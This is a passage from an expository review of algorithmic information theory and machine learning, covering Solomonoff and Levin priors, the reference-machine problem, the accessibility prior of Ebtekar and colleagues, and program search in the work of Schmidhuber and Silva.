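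### Noisy data

On random data, the shortest program and the shortest two-part code behave differently. Km, the length of the shortest program, is a whole number of bits, so the ratio between the values of 2^(−Km) for a next bit of 0 and a next bit of 1 is a power of two. After rescaling, the probability of a 1 can only be 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/5, 4/5 and so on. If a coin gives 1 with probability 5/12, which is midway between 1/3 and 1/2, the learner's prediction is off by at least 1/12 on every toss, however many it has seen.

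This can also make decisions worse. Hutter describes a machine on which the learner, with high probability, keeps assigning probability 2/3 to a 0 even though the coin is fair. If the loss is 1 for wrongly predicting 0 and 2/3 for wrongly predicting 1, the learner always predicts 0, and its expected loss is 50% higher than that of someone who knows the coin is fair. Hutter doesn't expect Km to fail on sequences that occur in practice, and he says modest extra assumptions may be enough to guarantee good predictions.

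A two-part code avoids the problem because "a coin with probability 5/12" can be the hypothesis. Poland and Hutter proved that its predictions converge, but the total error can still be large. In their second example, the true source is a fair coin and the rivals are N coins with probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, all with equal weight. The total squared error in the probability of a 1 is at least (N − 4)/84, so it grows at least linearly with N, while the upper bound on the mixture's error grows with the logarithm of N.

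However, the error follows a different pattern here than in the switch example, where the predicted probability is off by 1/2 for 1,023 steps. With the coins, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for a very long time, and the total is large only because so many small errors add up. Poland and Hutter call the switch pattern critical and the coin pattern tolerable in practice, and they suggest that cumulative error may be the wrong measure of how fast such a learner converges.

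Correct predictions also don't imply a correct explanation. Suppose the true hypothesis is "zeros forever", with weight 1/8, and its only rival, with weight 7/8, gives a 1 the probability 2^−t at step t. As the zeros accumulate, the rival's weight multiplied by the probability it gives the data falls towards 0.25, while the same product for the true hypothesis stays at 0.125. The learner therefore keeps the false hypothesis forever, although its predictions quickly become almost perfect.

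### When one hypothesis is enough

Using the best hypothesis alone differs little from using a mixture if that hypothesis is far ahead. In the earlier example of 100 labels, the 30-bit rule beat "all yes" by 6.7 bits, so a mixture of the two would give "all yes" less than 1% of the weight. If the lead is only one or two bits, as in the five-program case, the difference may not be small, particularly if many other hypotheses are close behind.

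Poland and Hutter cite proofs that the error also falls rapidly when observations are independent, provided the weights of the long hypotheses are a little smaller than the Kraft inequality requires. Their own bounds carry over to classification for any sequence of inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the learner eventually selects the true hypothesis with probability 1. These results hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list; otherwise, both methods can fail badly.

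A mixture is safer than a single hypothesis when the future may differ from the past. In the example of the switch, the hypotheses agree on all the data and differ on when a change will come, so data from before the change cannot separate them. A mixture is also safer when the stakes of a single decision are very high, because it retains the probability of the less likely outcomes. However, a mixture often takes more computation. Poland and Hutter observe that much of machine learning in effect uses a single hypothesis, because it fits one model with a penalty against overfitting and then predicts with that model alone.

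### The rules side by side

In the table, K is the description length of the true source and n is the number of symbols.

| | Shortest description (Kolmogorov) | Weighing by length (Solomonoff) | Charging for time (Levin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | The shortest program, or the hypothesis with the shortest two-part code | Every program that fits, weighted by 2^−length | The program with the lowest Kt, or every program with its weight divided by its running time |
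| Output | One explanation and its predictions | A probability for each next symbol | One explanation, or a probability for each next symbol |
| Computability | Incomputable over all programs; computable for suitably restricted hypotheses | Predictions computable only in the limit | Computable, but usually far too slow to run in full |
| Guarantee | Two-part code: total error of order 2^K, if the truth is on the list | Total error of order K for every computable source | Mixture: total error of order log n for sources computable in polynomial time |
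| Typical failure | Ignores close rivals; a single deterministic program also mishandles noise | Loses its guarantee when a learner cuts the computation short | Misses short programs that run for a long time |
| When to choose it | Someone needs a rule to inspect or apply cheaply, and the best hypothesis has a clear lead | As a standard for judging other predictors, or in practice over a limited list of hypotheses | The learner has to search for programs on a limited computing budget |

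## Choosing the reference machine and justifying the choice

By the invariance theorem, switching to another reference machine changes any complexity by at most the length of a translator. On short data, even a 100-bit translator, about thirteen characters of plain text, can change which hypothesis is preferred.

In the example of the 100 labels, the 30-bit rule beat "all yes" by 6.7 bits on a machine we will call U. A second machine, V, could also have a 5-bit program for "all yes" but no short program for the rule. The shortest way to express the rule on V would then be to run U's 30-bit program through a 100-bit translator.

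| Hypothesis | Bits on U | Total on U | Bits on V | Total on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All yes" | 5 | 55.6 | 5 | 55.6 |
| The more specific rule | 30 | 48.9 | 130 | 148.9 |

On V, "all yes" is 93.3 bits shorter than the rule. The odds have gone from about a hundred to one in favour of the rule to about 10^28 to one against it, although the labels are the same. If the translators in the two directions each take 100 bits, the gap between two hypotheses can change by up to 200 bits, because one description may get longer while the other gets shorter.

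More data will eventually correct the ranking. If the exceptions stay at 10% for "all yes" and 2% for the rule, each new label adds about a third of a bit to the rule's advantage. Under V, "all yes" still ranks first at 350 labels and the rule ranks first at 400, whereas under U the rule already ranked first by 100. But some problems never supply enough data. In the task with nineteen inputs and nineteen labels, a complete table of answers takes 81 bits, less than the translator. Anyone who builds such a learner can check for this problem by recomputing the ranking in a second reasonable language. If the order reverses, the choice of language is affecting the ranking more than the data are.

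Sterkenburg points out that the invariance theorem is reassuring only if the two machines are chosen before the sequence. The difference in complexity per symbol then goes to zero as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is chosen first, two machines chosen afterwards can assign it complexities that differ by any amount.

Markus Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). If s is the result of a million coin tosses, a random program on an ordinary machine prints s with probability about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints s if its program is 0. If its program is a 1 followed by a program for the ordinary machine, it runs that program. The second machine is also universal, and it gives s a probability above 1/2.

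### Every prior favours the simple in some code

Müller's second machine looks rigged, but the definition of a universal machine doesn't exclude it. Any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some code. If someone gives the odd cubic f2 a probability of 1/2 and the straight line f1 a probability of 1/1024, the matching code describes f2 in 1 bit and f1 in 10, so they can truthfully say they prefer the simpler hypothesis. Sterkenburg therefore treats "simple" as relative to a code, just as "probable" is relative to a distribution. The advice to prefer simple hypotheses doesn't rule out any prior until someone decides which codes are legitimate.

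Solomonoff's priors are slightly more constrained than priors in general, because each must give some probability to every computable source. This constrains them only in the long run. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result that such a prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length.

The freedom to choose the reference machine also makes it uninformative to call a working method an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor within a given time limit. Every programmed method therefore approximates the prior on some machine.

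### A random walk among machines

Müller noticed that his rigged machine is harder to imitate than his ordinary one. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with one extra bit of program, but the ordinary machine can imitate the rigged one only if its program contains the million bits of s. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, one could measure how natural a machine is without relying on taste.

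He turned this into a random walk. Fixing the first bit of a universal machine's input gives another machine, which reads the rest of the input. For at least one of the two possible bits, the new machine is also universal. The walk moves to that machine and repeats the step. If both new machines are universal, a coin toss decides between them. If the walk settled into fixed long-run frequencies, each machine could be weighted by its frequency, and the weighted average of the machines' probabilities would be a prior that didn't depend on any one machine.

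Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle. He constructed a series of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. M1 reads one bit, M2 reads two, and in general Mi reads i bits. If they are all zeros, Mi turns into a standard machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third, so the chance of never leaving is

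1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ... ≈ 0.29.

A walk that reaches M1 therefore has at least a 29% chance of moving along the series forever. As a result, every machine has a long-run frequency of zero, so the frequencies can't be used as weights. Müller compares M1 to a computer virus because each machine in the series is a slightly modified copy of the one before.

Some smaller collections of machines have stable frequencies. In Müller's example, all the machines share a reset word. Whenever that word appears in the input, the machine goes back to simulating one fixed universal machine. The frequencies exist because the walk keeps returning to the same place, but someone had to choose the reset word and the fixed machine.

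A second proof makes the problem clearer. Suppose we swap two outputs on every machine, so that a machine that used to print a million zeros now prints s, and vice versa. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. But on the relabelled version of an ordinary machine, s has a very short program and the million zeros need about a million bits. No criterion based only on how machines imitate one another can distinguish the ordinary machine from its relabelled version. In Müller's physical example, the strings describe the particles in a box of gas. A description can list the positions or the velocities first, in various data formats, and changing the format amounts to renaming the states of the gas.

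Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. His theorems cover only the random walk, though, and he argues informally for the wider conclusion, which concerns criteria that ignore what the strings stand for. Someone could still prefer a machine because it is easy to build from physical parts, or because it matches what people find neat, as Levin suspects. These reasons come from outside the theory, and a critic can dispute them like any other assumption about the world. In *Law without law* (2017), Müller fixes an arbitrary universal machine, citing the invariance inequalities.

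### What the razor adds to dominance

Even finding a natural machine wouldn't settle whether Occam's razor explains the success of Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg, who made a similar argument in 2016, holds that the razor does not explain it. The proof that the prior learns every computable source relies on dominance, which limits the regret relative to a hypothesis of weight w to −log w bits, regardless of why the hypothesis has that weight.

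A 30-bit hypothesis normally has a weight of 2^−30, which limits the regret to 30 bits. Suppose a perverse learner instead gives it a weight of 2^−500 and moves the rest of its weight to hypotheses that take thousands of bits to state. The limit rises to 500 bits but is still finite, so the predictions still converge to the right ones if the hypothesis is true.

The representation theorem, which Sterkenburg credits partly to Ian Wood and colleagues and partly to his own work, shows that Solomonoff's priors don't form a separate class based on simplicity. This answers the objection that this learner isn't using a proper Solomonoff prior. In the usual definition, a universal machine receives fair coin flips, so a program's weight depends only on its length. But if the coin comes up 1 nine times out of ten, a program made of ten 1s has a weight of 0.35 and a program made of three 0s has a weight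 of 0.001, so the longer program counts about 350 times as much.

According to the theorem, the biased coin and the fair coin still produce exactly the same class of priors if we consider all the suitable universal machines in each case. So does any other computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Mixtures of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with any computable weights, also produce this class. Every Solomonoff prior therefore has a definition in which short programs have no special role. This means that the preference for short programs depends on which definition we use, unlike dominance, which holds under all of them.

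A defender of the razor can partly answer this by pointing out that the weights of infinitely many hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so no learner can always favour longer descriptions. If a computable weighting gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^−20, the matching code describes that hypothesis in 20 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is then at most 20 bits plus the length of a program that computes the weights. Some preference for short descriptions is unavoidable in the long run. However, the program that computes the weights may be long, which is the translator problem again. The preference also follows from the weights having a finite sum, which is no reason to expect the world to be simple.

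Sterkenburg seems right about convergence in the limit. His argument matters less for the speed of learning, because a learner with a hundred labels has a much better chance with a regret of 30 bits than with one of 500. But dominance doesn't determine which hypotheses should get the smaller regret bound, so someone still has to choose them.

### Agreement in the limit

Proponents often answer the problem of machine dependence by arguing that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. If a computable source generates the data, two learners with different machines both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other. Proponents answer a separate problem, that Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, by using computable approximations. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that the two answers conflict, because computable approximations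 don't always converge to each other.

Putnam's construction is an example. It turns one learner's approximation into a computable sequence that this learner never learns. A second learner, using a machine on which the sequence has a short and fast program, will soon predict every symbol with near certainty. The two learners' predictions therefore disagree forever, even though both receive the same data.

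Incomputable predictors built on different machines eventually agree, but nobody can use them, and with computable predictors the choice of machine may affect predictions forever. Two learners can avoid this problem by using the same list of computable hypotheses, perhaps with different weights. Their predictions then converge if the true source is on the list. But such a list can't include every computable source, so the learners give up the universality that made Solomonoff's prior attractive.

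Eventual agreement also doesn't help when there is little data. In the example of the 100 labels, the machines agree by 400 labels, which is too late for someone who has to act on the first 100. Even for the incomputable priors, the agreement holds only with probability 1. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of them, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

### Simple from where the learner stands

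Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and propose replacing it with accessibility. They follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who argues that we have to favour the methods we have access to. Information is accessible to a learner if a short instruction is enough to retrieve or compute it. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, one can write out the whole play, supply a compressed file, give a command that downloads it, or just write "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who has a copy. Each is shorter than the one before but requires the reader to have more to begin with.

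This gives a new reason to prefer f1 to f2. We can easily write a learning program that settles on f1 after the first example, f(4) = 4. To write one that settles on f2, we would first have to see all three examples, because the program would have to contain information equivalent to them.

They give the reference machine a second tape, q, which contains everything the learner already has, such as software, textbooks and a snapshot of the web. They call q an oracle, but here it is stored data and doesn't have to answer questions that no program can. The machine and q together are the learner's information vantage point. The new prior, M^q, is Solomonoff's prior for a machine that can also read q.

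Switching languages then adds far fewer bits. If q contains the translator between V and U, a program on V needs to include only the translator's address. In the example of the 100 labels, a 5-bit address brings the rule to 35 bits, which is 1.7 bits shorter than "all yes". A 10-bit address would make it 3.3 bits longer than "all yes". The choice of machine now changes the length by a few bits instead of a hundred, but on a small data set those few bits can still decide which rule is chosen.

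The organisation of q therefore matters as well as its contents. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library of every possible 410-page book. It is useless as background information because the directions to any particular book are about as long as the book.

The learner also has to treat its past observations either as data or as part of q. Suppose it has seen a million zeros. If they are the beginning of the sequence it is predicting, the probability of a 1 has become very small. If they are in q and a new sequence begins, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed minimum, however many zeros q contains. The learner is then compared with other methods on the new sequence alone, and one of those methods starts with a 1. Restarting this way limits the regret in each episode separately, but the limits add up. With a limit of 20 bits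 per episode, a hundred episodes allow a total regret of 2,000 bits, whereas a learner that treats them as one long sequence has a limit of 20 bits in total.

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that using a finite q is equivalent to using an ordinary Solomonoff prior on a different machine with q built in. They still have to choose a machine, but they give a reason for their choice. The learner doesn't select q to suit a favourite hypothesis, because q is whatever information the learner has.

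### What a better predictor would have to contain

Their main result, Theorem 3, limits how much better any rival could do. Let p be the rival's complete code, which may be infinitely long, and let x be the data. The information that p contains about x beyond q is the number of bits by which adding p to q lowers the log loss on x:

MI^q(p : x) = −log M^q(x) + log M^(p,q)(x).

The theorem states that, on every sequence x,

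(loss of M^q) − (loss of the rival) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

where the constant c depends only on the reference machine, and not on p, q or x.

The proof is short and can be followed with numbers. Suppose the learner's loss on the data is 1,000 bits with q on the second tape, 900 with p, and 700 with both.

1. With p on the tape, a fixed short program can run the rival. The loss of 900 bits is therefore at most c bits more than the rival's own loss.
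2. So the learner that has q loses at most 1,000 − 900 + c = 100 + c bits more than the rival.
3. Adding p to q saves 300 bits, which is the information p contains about the data beyond q. Adding q to p saves 200 bits. The difference between these two savings is again 100.
4. Extra information can't raise the loss by more than a constant, because a program can ignore it. The second saving is therefore never much below zero, and dropping it leaves the simpler limit of 300 + c bits.

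The older bound for Solomonoff's prior depends on the total length of the rival's description. If the rival's code contains a million random bits unrelated to the data x, the older bound allows a regret of about a million bits. The new bound allows hardly any, because those bits contain no information about x.

A rival can still win easily if its code contains the answers, such as a copy of the test set. A further theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a code. Suppose an engineer generates p from q, r bits of new instructions and any number of coin flips. The expected value of MI^q(p : x) is then at most r bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits through luck is at most about one in a million. To apply this to real engineers, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that all physical processes are computable. An engineer's thinking is then a computation on the information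 she already has, and it can't create information about data she hasn't seen.

### No better method, but perhaps no good one

The theorem implies that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M^q, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that M^q itself may not predict well. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, for example, M^q loses about one bit per toss, and so does every other feasible method.

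They also prove that, when the data come from a computable source, the number of bits needed to specify the source from q bounds the expected extra loss relative to any rival, computable or not. But they consider this a weaker result, because a learner's information restricts which predictors people can build, not what nature can do. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician M. J. Schervish, who joked that computability limits statisticians but, as far as he knew, not nature. Sterkenburg also draws a related distinction between being reliable on every computable source and doing as well as any computable method.

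Theorem 3 also applies only to log loss. If the learner must guess 0 or 1 each time, and the loss is the number of wrong guesses, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which M^q gets every symbol wrong. Over 1,000 symbols, M^q makes 1,000 errors, while a learner that always guesses the more common symbol makes at most 500, even though "always 0" and "always 1" contain almost no information about the data. The sequence is incomputable and seems unlikely to come up naturally, but the theorem can't be extended to wrong guesses without some further condition.

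A more serious practical limitation is that the theorem ignores computing time. It compares M^q, which nobody can run, with methods that people can run, so it does not help an engineer choose between two programs that are both fast enough to use. Ignoring computing time also makes "accessible" a very broad term. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, looks inaccessible from the vantage point of 1960, but that with unlimited computation perhaps even Plato could have found it.

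One practical result of their analysis is that a learner can approximate M^q by dividing its time among programs, as universal search does. Such a learner competes with every short and fast predictor, but it has universal search's exponential slowdown. They leave to future work a version of accessibility that takes time into account.

### Which disagreements a proof could settle

The two sides agree on the theorems. Sterkenburg proves the regret bound himself before questioning its usefulness, and Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. Several mathematical questions remain open, such as whether some version of Theorem 3 holds for other kinds of loss. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect it may, if the bound also counts a certain kind of incomputable information about the data.

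Sterkenburg compares arguments for induction based on guarantees like Theorem 3 to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed but tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. Theorem 3 gives no reason to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow. It does give someone choosing among the available methods a reason to be satisfied with the choice, because it limits how much worse that choice can do than the alternatives. This reason depends on assuming that human designers are computable and on measuring success by log loss.

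The two sides also disagree about whether an uncomputable ideal is useful. Sterkenburg thinks that the advice to approximate it amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and that thinking hard about a learner's inevitable bias is more helpful. Ebtekar and colleagues want to use M^q as a baseline. Their example is an image classifier that recognises water birds by the water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake on the same training data, the data are at fault, and the remedy is to supply the information that leads people to a better conclusion. If M^q would avoid the mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm may exist. This framing is sensible, but applying it requires an estimate of what M^q would predict, and any estimate that can be computed in a reasonable time depends on choices that the theory doesn't determine.

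## Searching for short programs from a few examples

Universal search works on an ordinary computer if the problem has a short, fast solution. *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (Schmidhuber, 1995) applied it to learning from examples. The journal version is *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). Each candidate program writes out the weights of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The goal is to find a short program whose network gets every training example right.

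### A hundred weights from three examples

The network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their weighted sum. In one task, the correct output is the number of 1s among the inputs, so every weight has to be 1. In another, it is the sum of the positions of the 1s, so the weight at position i has to be i. The learner gets three examples, each a set of 100 input values with its correct output. Infinitely many sets of weights fit all three examples, and nearly all of them give wrong outputs for other inputs.

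Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated both experiments and found the same solutions. In their version, a program is a row of numbers in cells that count from 0. Some of the numbers are codes for one of 13 instructions, and others tell an instruction which cell to use. The shortest solutions to the counting task have four numbers, and one of them is

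1, 0, 2, 0.

Here "1, 0" means "write the contents of cell 0 into the next weight", and "2, 0" means "jump to cell 0". Cell 0 contains the program's first number, 1, so the program writes 1 into each weight in turn until it runs out of weights, which takes 201 steps. The eight-number solution to the positions task reserves a spare cell, adds 1 to it, writes the result into the next weight and jumps back to the addition.

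| Task | Length of shortest solution | Programs run | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the 1s | 4 numbers | 74 | 17,384 |
| Adding their positions | 8 numbers | 34,341 | 6,989,479 |
| Adding their positions, with a different instruction for writing weights | 9 numbers | 227,417 | 38,551,962 |

Every program that fitted the three examples also gave the right output on all other inputs. There were so few candidates that a wrong one could have matched all three examples only by a remarkable coincidence.

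According to the 1997 abstract, the method can generalise on certain toy problems in a way that earlier neural network algorithms could not match. Piepenbrock and Brugman expect gradient descent, the standard way of training a network by small corrections to its weights, to do badly here because an example only corrects the weights whose inputs are 1. They didn't run the comparison, but a short calculation supports them. Suppose all weights start at zero, each training input has 50 ones, and each pair of training inputs shares 25 of them. Every correction adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so training ends with each weight equal to half the number of examples in which its input was 1. These weights give the correct output, 50, on all three examples, but they give 37.5 on a new input with 50 ones, 25 of them shared with each training input. On the positions task, which needs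 a hundred different weights, the same procedure can produce at most eight.

However, the comparison favors the search. Someone who knew that all the weights were equal could build this into the network, which could then learn to count from a single example by gradient descent. The programming language builds in a weaker assumption of the same kind, because a short program with a loop can write a hundred weights that follow a rule. If the true weights were a hundred unrelated numbers, every program for them would be long and the search would be hopeless, but gradient descent would find them from a hundred sufficiently varied examples. The 1997 abstract concludes that much remains to be done before large-scale applications are feasible.

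### The instruction set

The last row of the table shows how sensitive the search is to the language. Piepenbrock and Brugman replaced the instruction that writes the next weight with one that must also specify which weight to write. The solution became only one number longer, a trivial difference by the standards of the invariance theorem, but the search took more than five times as many steps.

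Other decisions in the replication also made the search easier. Programs could use at most 10 cells of working memory instead of the original 1,000, because a larger limit adds a huge number of possible programs. The search also skipped obviously invalid programs. These decisions change which programs a limited search will reach, though not what the 13 instructions can express.

Another re-implementation, cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs*, searches directly for a program that counts the 1s, without a network. Its programming language has eight instructions of three bits each. The search finds a five-instruction, 15-bit program that starts a total at zero, reads the next bit, adds it to the total, and repeats until the input ends. The program needs 402 steps. It gets only 2^8 = 256 in phase 23 of the search, but gets 512 in phase 24 and succeeds. The search took about a second on a laptop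 and ran programs 770,603 times, counting repeats. The program was right on all 200 held-out inputs.

One of the eight instructions jumps back for as long as there is input left to read, so the designer had already supplied part of the solution. Adding more such instructions increases the number of bits needed to encode each one, so a designer has to guess which operations the solutions will need. If a ninth instruction combined reading a bit with adding it, the program would shrink to four instructions of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits each, or 12.7 bits, and the search would be about five times faster. But a five-instruction program that didn't use the new instruction would grow from 15 bits to 15.8 and take almost twice as long to find.

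In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber changed the language more radically. They describe a network's weights by frequencies, much as one can describe a sound by its pitches. Equal weights need only one number, and smoothly varying weights need only a few. Schmidhuber (2015) reports in *On Learning to Think* that large networks had learned by 2013 to drive simulated cars from video, but that the work on large networks relied on compact encodings because the space of general programs was too big. According to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), neither Schmidhuber's 1997 method nor related theoretical approaches led directly to a practical way of training neural networks at scale.

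### Reusing earlier solutions

The search starts from scratch on both tasks above, although a solution to either one already contains a loop that writes weights. Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, extended universal search to a series of problems. The system stores each successful program permanently and spends part of its time on new programs that call or adapt the stored ones. If a new problem takes 40 bits from scratch but 15 bits using an old solution, reuse makes the search about 33 million times faster. If the old solutions are useless and half the time went to trying them, the search takes only twice as long. In *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, Schmidhuber explains that a program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, and therefore how search time is divided. He tested the system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires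 at least 2^n − 1 moves to transfer a stack of n disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The system learned a solver for any number of disks after practising on a simpler task with strings of symbols. The benefit depends on the order of the problems, because the solution to an easy one must contain something that the next one needs.

### Searches that see only a score

All these searches become impractical once the shortest solution is more than a few instructions long. Silva asks how much computation a cleverer search could save. He considers methods whose only information about a candidate program is its score, such as how many terms of a sequence it reproduces. These include evolutionary methods, which keep modifying the candidates that score best, and universal search. They don't include gradient descent, because it also uses the slope of the loss.

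Silva treats a program as a form with blanks, which he calls fields. One field might be the operation in a given slot, and another the register (a storage place for a number) that an operation reads. Whether a score helps the search depends on how many fields have to be right before the score changes. Similarly, a thief can open a combination padlock quickly if each dial clicks at the right digit, but has to search through the combinations if nothing happens until every dial is right.

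To define this, Silva starts from a candidate that scores badly. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, but some simultaneous change to all of them improves it. The coupling width, κ, is the size of the largest coupled set. If each field has d possible values, and m of the ways of setting the coupled fields improve the score, then in the worst case a search must score on the order of

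(d − 1)^κ / m

candidates before it finds an improvement. The proof imagines an opponent who hides the good settings. Until all κ fields differ from the starting point, the score stays the same and the search learns nothing. There are (d − 1)^κ ways to change them all, and the opponent can place the m good ones where the search will look last. Choosing candidates at random doesn't avoid the bound on average.

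In Silva's programs, each field that specifies one of eight registers multiplies the number of candidates by seven, and each field that specifies an operation multiplies it by 53. Five coupled fields therefore give 16,807 candidates if they all specify registers and about 418 million if they all specify operations.

He also constructs a family of problems in which the score shows progress one block of fields at a time. For programs with 20 unknown fields, each with two possible values, his formula gives the following averages for the best possible search.

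| Fields that must be right together | Candidates scored on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 524,000 |

All four rows have the same number of possible programs, about a million. The difference lies entirely in what the score reveals.

A method that uses the data can be much faster than one that uses only the score. In a related family, the unknown fields are the digits of a binary number, and every wrong program scores zero. A search by score needs about half a million attempts for 20 digits, but a method that uses the first term of the sequence can recover the whole number with a few arithmetic operations per digit.

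### A bit of structure saves at most a bit of search

Knowledge about the solution can replace search, and Silva puts a price on it. Suppose a designer reformulates the problem so that fewer fields are coupled. Let R be the number of bits in the shortest description of this reformulation, and let N be the length of the sequence s. Then

R + log₂(candidates still to score) ≥ c·K(s) − O(log N),

where K(s) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence and the last term is a small correction that grows with log N. The factor c is 0.995 for the choice of operations in his system and approaches 1 as the number of available operations grows. If the shortest program for a sequence has 60 bits and the designer builds in 40 bits of structure, the search still has to score around 2^20 candidates in the worst case, or about a million. One more bit of structure can at best halve that number.

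The law holds only under restrictive conditions. The score must indicate only whether a program reproduces the whole sequence, exactly one program may do so, and describing that program must take as many bits as picking one candidate from the entire search space. The remaining parts of the program may take only a few bits, and the reformulation must preserve the coupling and the single solution. The law is then close to a counting argument, because a yes-or-no hint can at most halve a list of equally plausible candidates. Silva acknowledges that, when only one setting improves the score, his earlier bound reduces to a known result about needle-in-a-haystack search. He adds a treatment of coupled fields and accounts for the number of bits needed to reformulate a problem.

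The bound is also a worst case. Many scores give partial credit, so a search can improve a program step by step. When the score gives no partial credit, any speedup has to come from knowledge about the solution or from a method that reads the data. The bound therefore explains why decades of cleverer general-purpose search have not removed the exponential search time from universal search.

Silva's system uses both. One component, backward propagation, works out how the operations in a program connect without using the score, then tests the few candidates that remain. (This is different from the backpropagation used to train neural networks.) Backward propagation is fast, but it can find only the kinds of programs it was built to construct, and Silva proves that it misses almost all the sequences that some program structures can produce. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy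 to compute but hard to reverse), every method that runs in polynomial time fails on almost all of some family of sequences, even though each sequence has a short and fast program. Pseudorandom generators pose the same obstacle for a learner with limited time.

### Compress the data and predict the rest

A program that reproduces the observed terms might simply list them, so Silva requires two things for a search to count as successful. The program must reproduce every observed term and have a shorter description than those terms, which rules out a list. The system must also predict every term of a block that it set aside before the search began. The prediction is a weighted vote of all the fitting programs that the search recorded, with weights of 2^−length, as in Solomonoff's mixture.

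The held-out block contains 20 terms or a quarter of the sequence, whichever is more. If those terms were random, a program would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. Silva also shuffled the terms of 321 sequences and ran the system on them. It accepted none of the 201 sequences whose order had carried the information. Of the other 120, it accepted six, which were all nearly constant or strongly biased, so a short program still described them after shuffling.

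The prediction and compression tests usually agree. Of the 3,914 sequences in the main experiment, 2,383 passed both, 27 passed only the prediction test, and 17 passed only the compression test. Most of the 27 failed the compression test because there was too little data. One of them counts the divisors of each whole number and gives the remainder when that count is divided by 2. The system found a program that predicted every held-out term but was 0.45 bits too long to count as compression. Dividing by a larger number makes each remainder carry more information, and a program of 97.7 bits then passed both tests.

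Holding terms back can rule out correct programs when data are scarce. The shortest sequences in the experiment had 40 terms, 20 of which were held out. If the terms are 0s and 1s, the other 20 carry 20 bits, and no program of 20 bits or more can pass, even if it is correct. Silva prefers to miss some correct programs rather than accept false ones. This is reasonable for claims of discovery, but a learner that only needs a prediction would have reason to use the program anyway.

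### What the 2,383 successes contain

The 61% success rate counts many sequences more than once. The collection includes the 256 elementary cellular automata, but Silva recorded only one cell from each row, so they give only 35 different sequences. It also includes 2,187 three-state automata, which give 666. In all, the 3,914 entries contain 2,095 distinct targets, and the system recovered 606 of them, or 29%. The duplicates raise the rate because the simplest behaviours are also the most common.

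The remaining 1,471 entries come mostly from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with each term replaced by its remainder after division by a small number. The system recovered 456 of them, or 31%. Some of these successes are less impressive than they sound. For example, the system recovered the exponents of the Mersenne primes when the divisor was 2, but failed with every larger divisor. Dividing by 2 gives a single 0 followed by 1s, because the exponents are all prime and 2 is the only even prime.

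Its most striking success is on Rule 30, a cellular automaton whose centre column looks random. From 375 terms, the system found a 74.5-bit program that correctly predicted the next 125. The program stores 512 cells as one long binary number and updates them all at once with bitwise operations. The instruction set suits this rule well, and Rule 30 was one of 14 examples Silva used to develop the system. The result shows that a search can recover a simple program behind chaotic data, but it is weaker evidence that the system would work on data its designer had not seen.

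The system failed when the program it found was no shorter than the observed terms, when no short program lay within its reach, or when the search ran out of time. The 12 failures among the elementary automata involve six distinct sequences, two of which are chaotic. Two others are simple. For one, the system found a program that compressed the data but mispredicted the remaining terms, and for the other it ran out of time. The search can thus miss a simple pattern if the instructions and strategies don't cover that kind of simplicity. On the encyclopedia's sequences, failed programs often reproduced 30% to 70% of the observed terms.

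The work is a preprint by a single author, who used the language model Claude to help write the code and to develop and check the proofs. He takes responsibility for all of it and has published the code and data. Until others have checked the long proofs, it seems sensible to rely more on the experiments, which anyone can repeat, than on the exact form of the law.

### Ten minutes or a day

Silva gave each sequence 600 seconds on one ordinary computer. Nearly all the failures ran to the limit, while the slowest success took 587 seconds, and only six failures ended in between. He takes this gap as consistent with exponential growth in search time, where a program is either found within the limit or would take far longer to find. But he notes that the system's internal deadlines affect the gap, and that longer programs took longer to find mainly because the strategies that find them run later.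 The experiment doesn't measure how fast search time grows.

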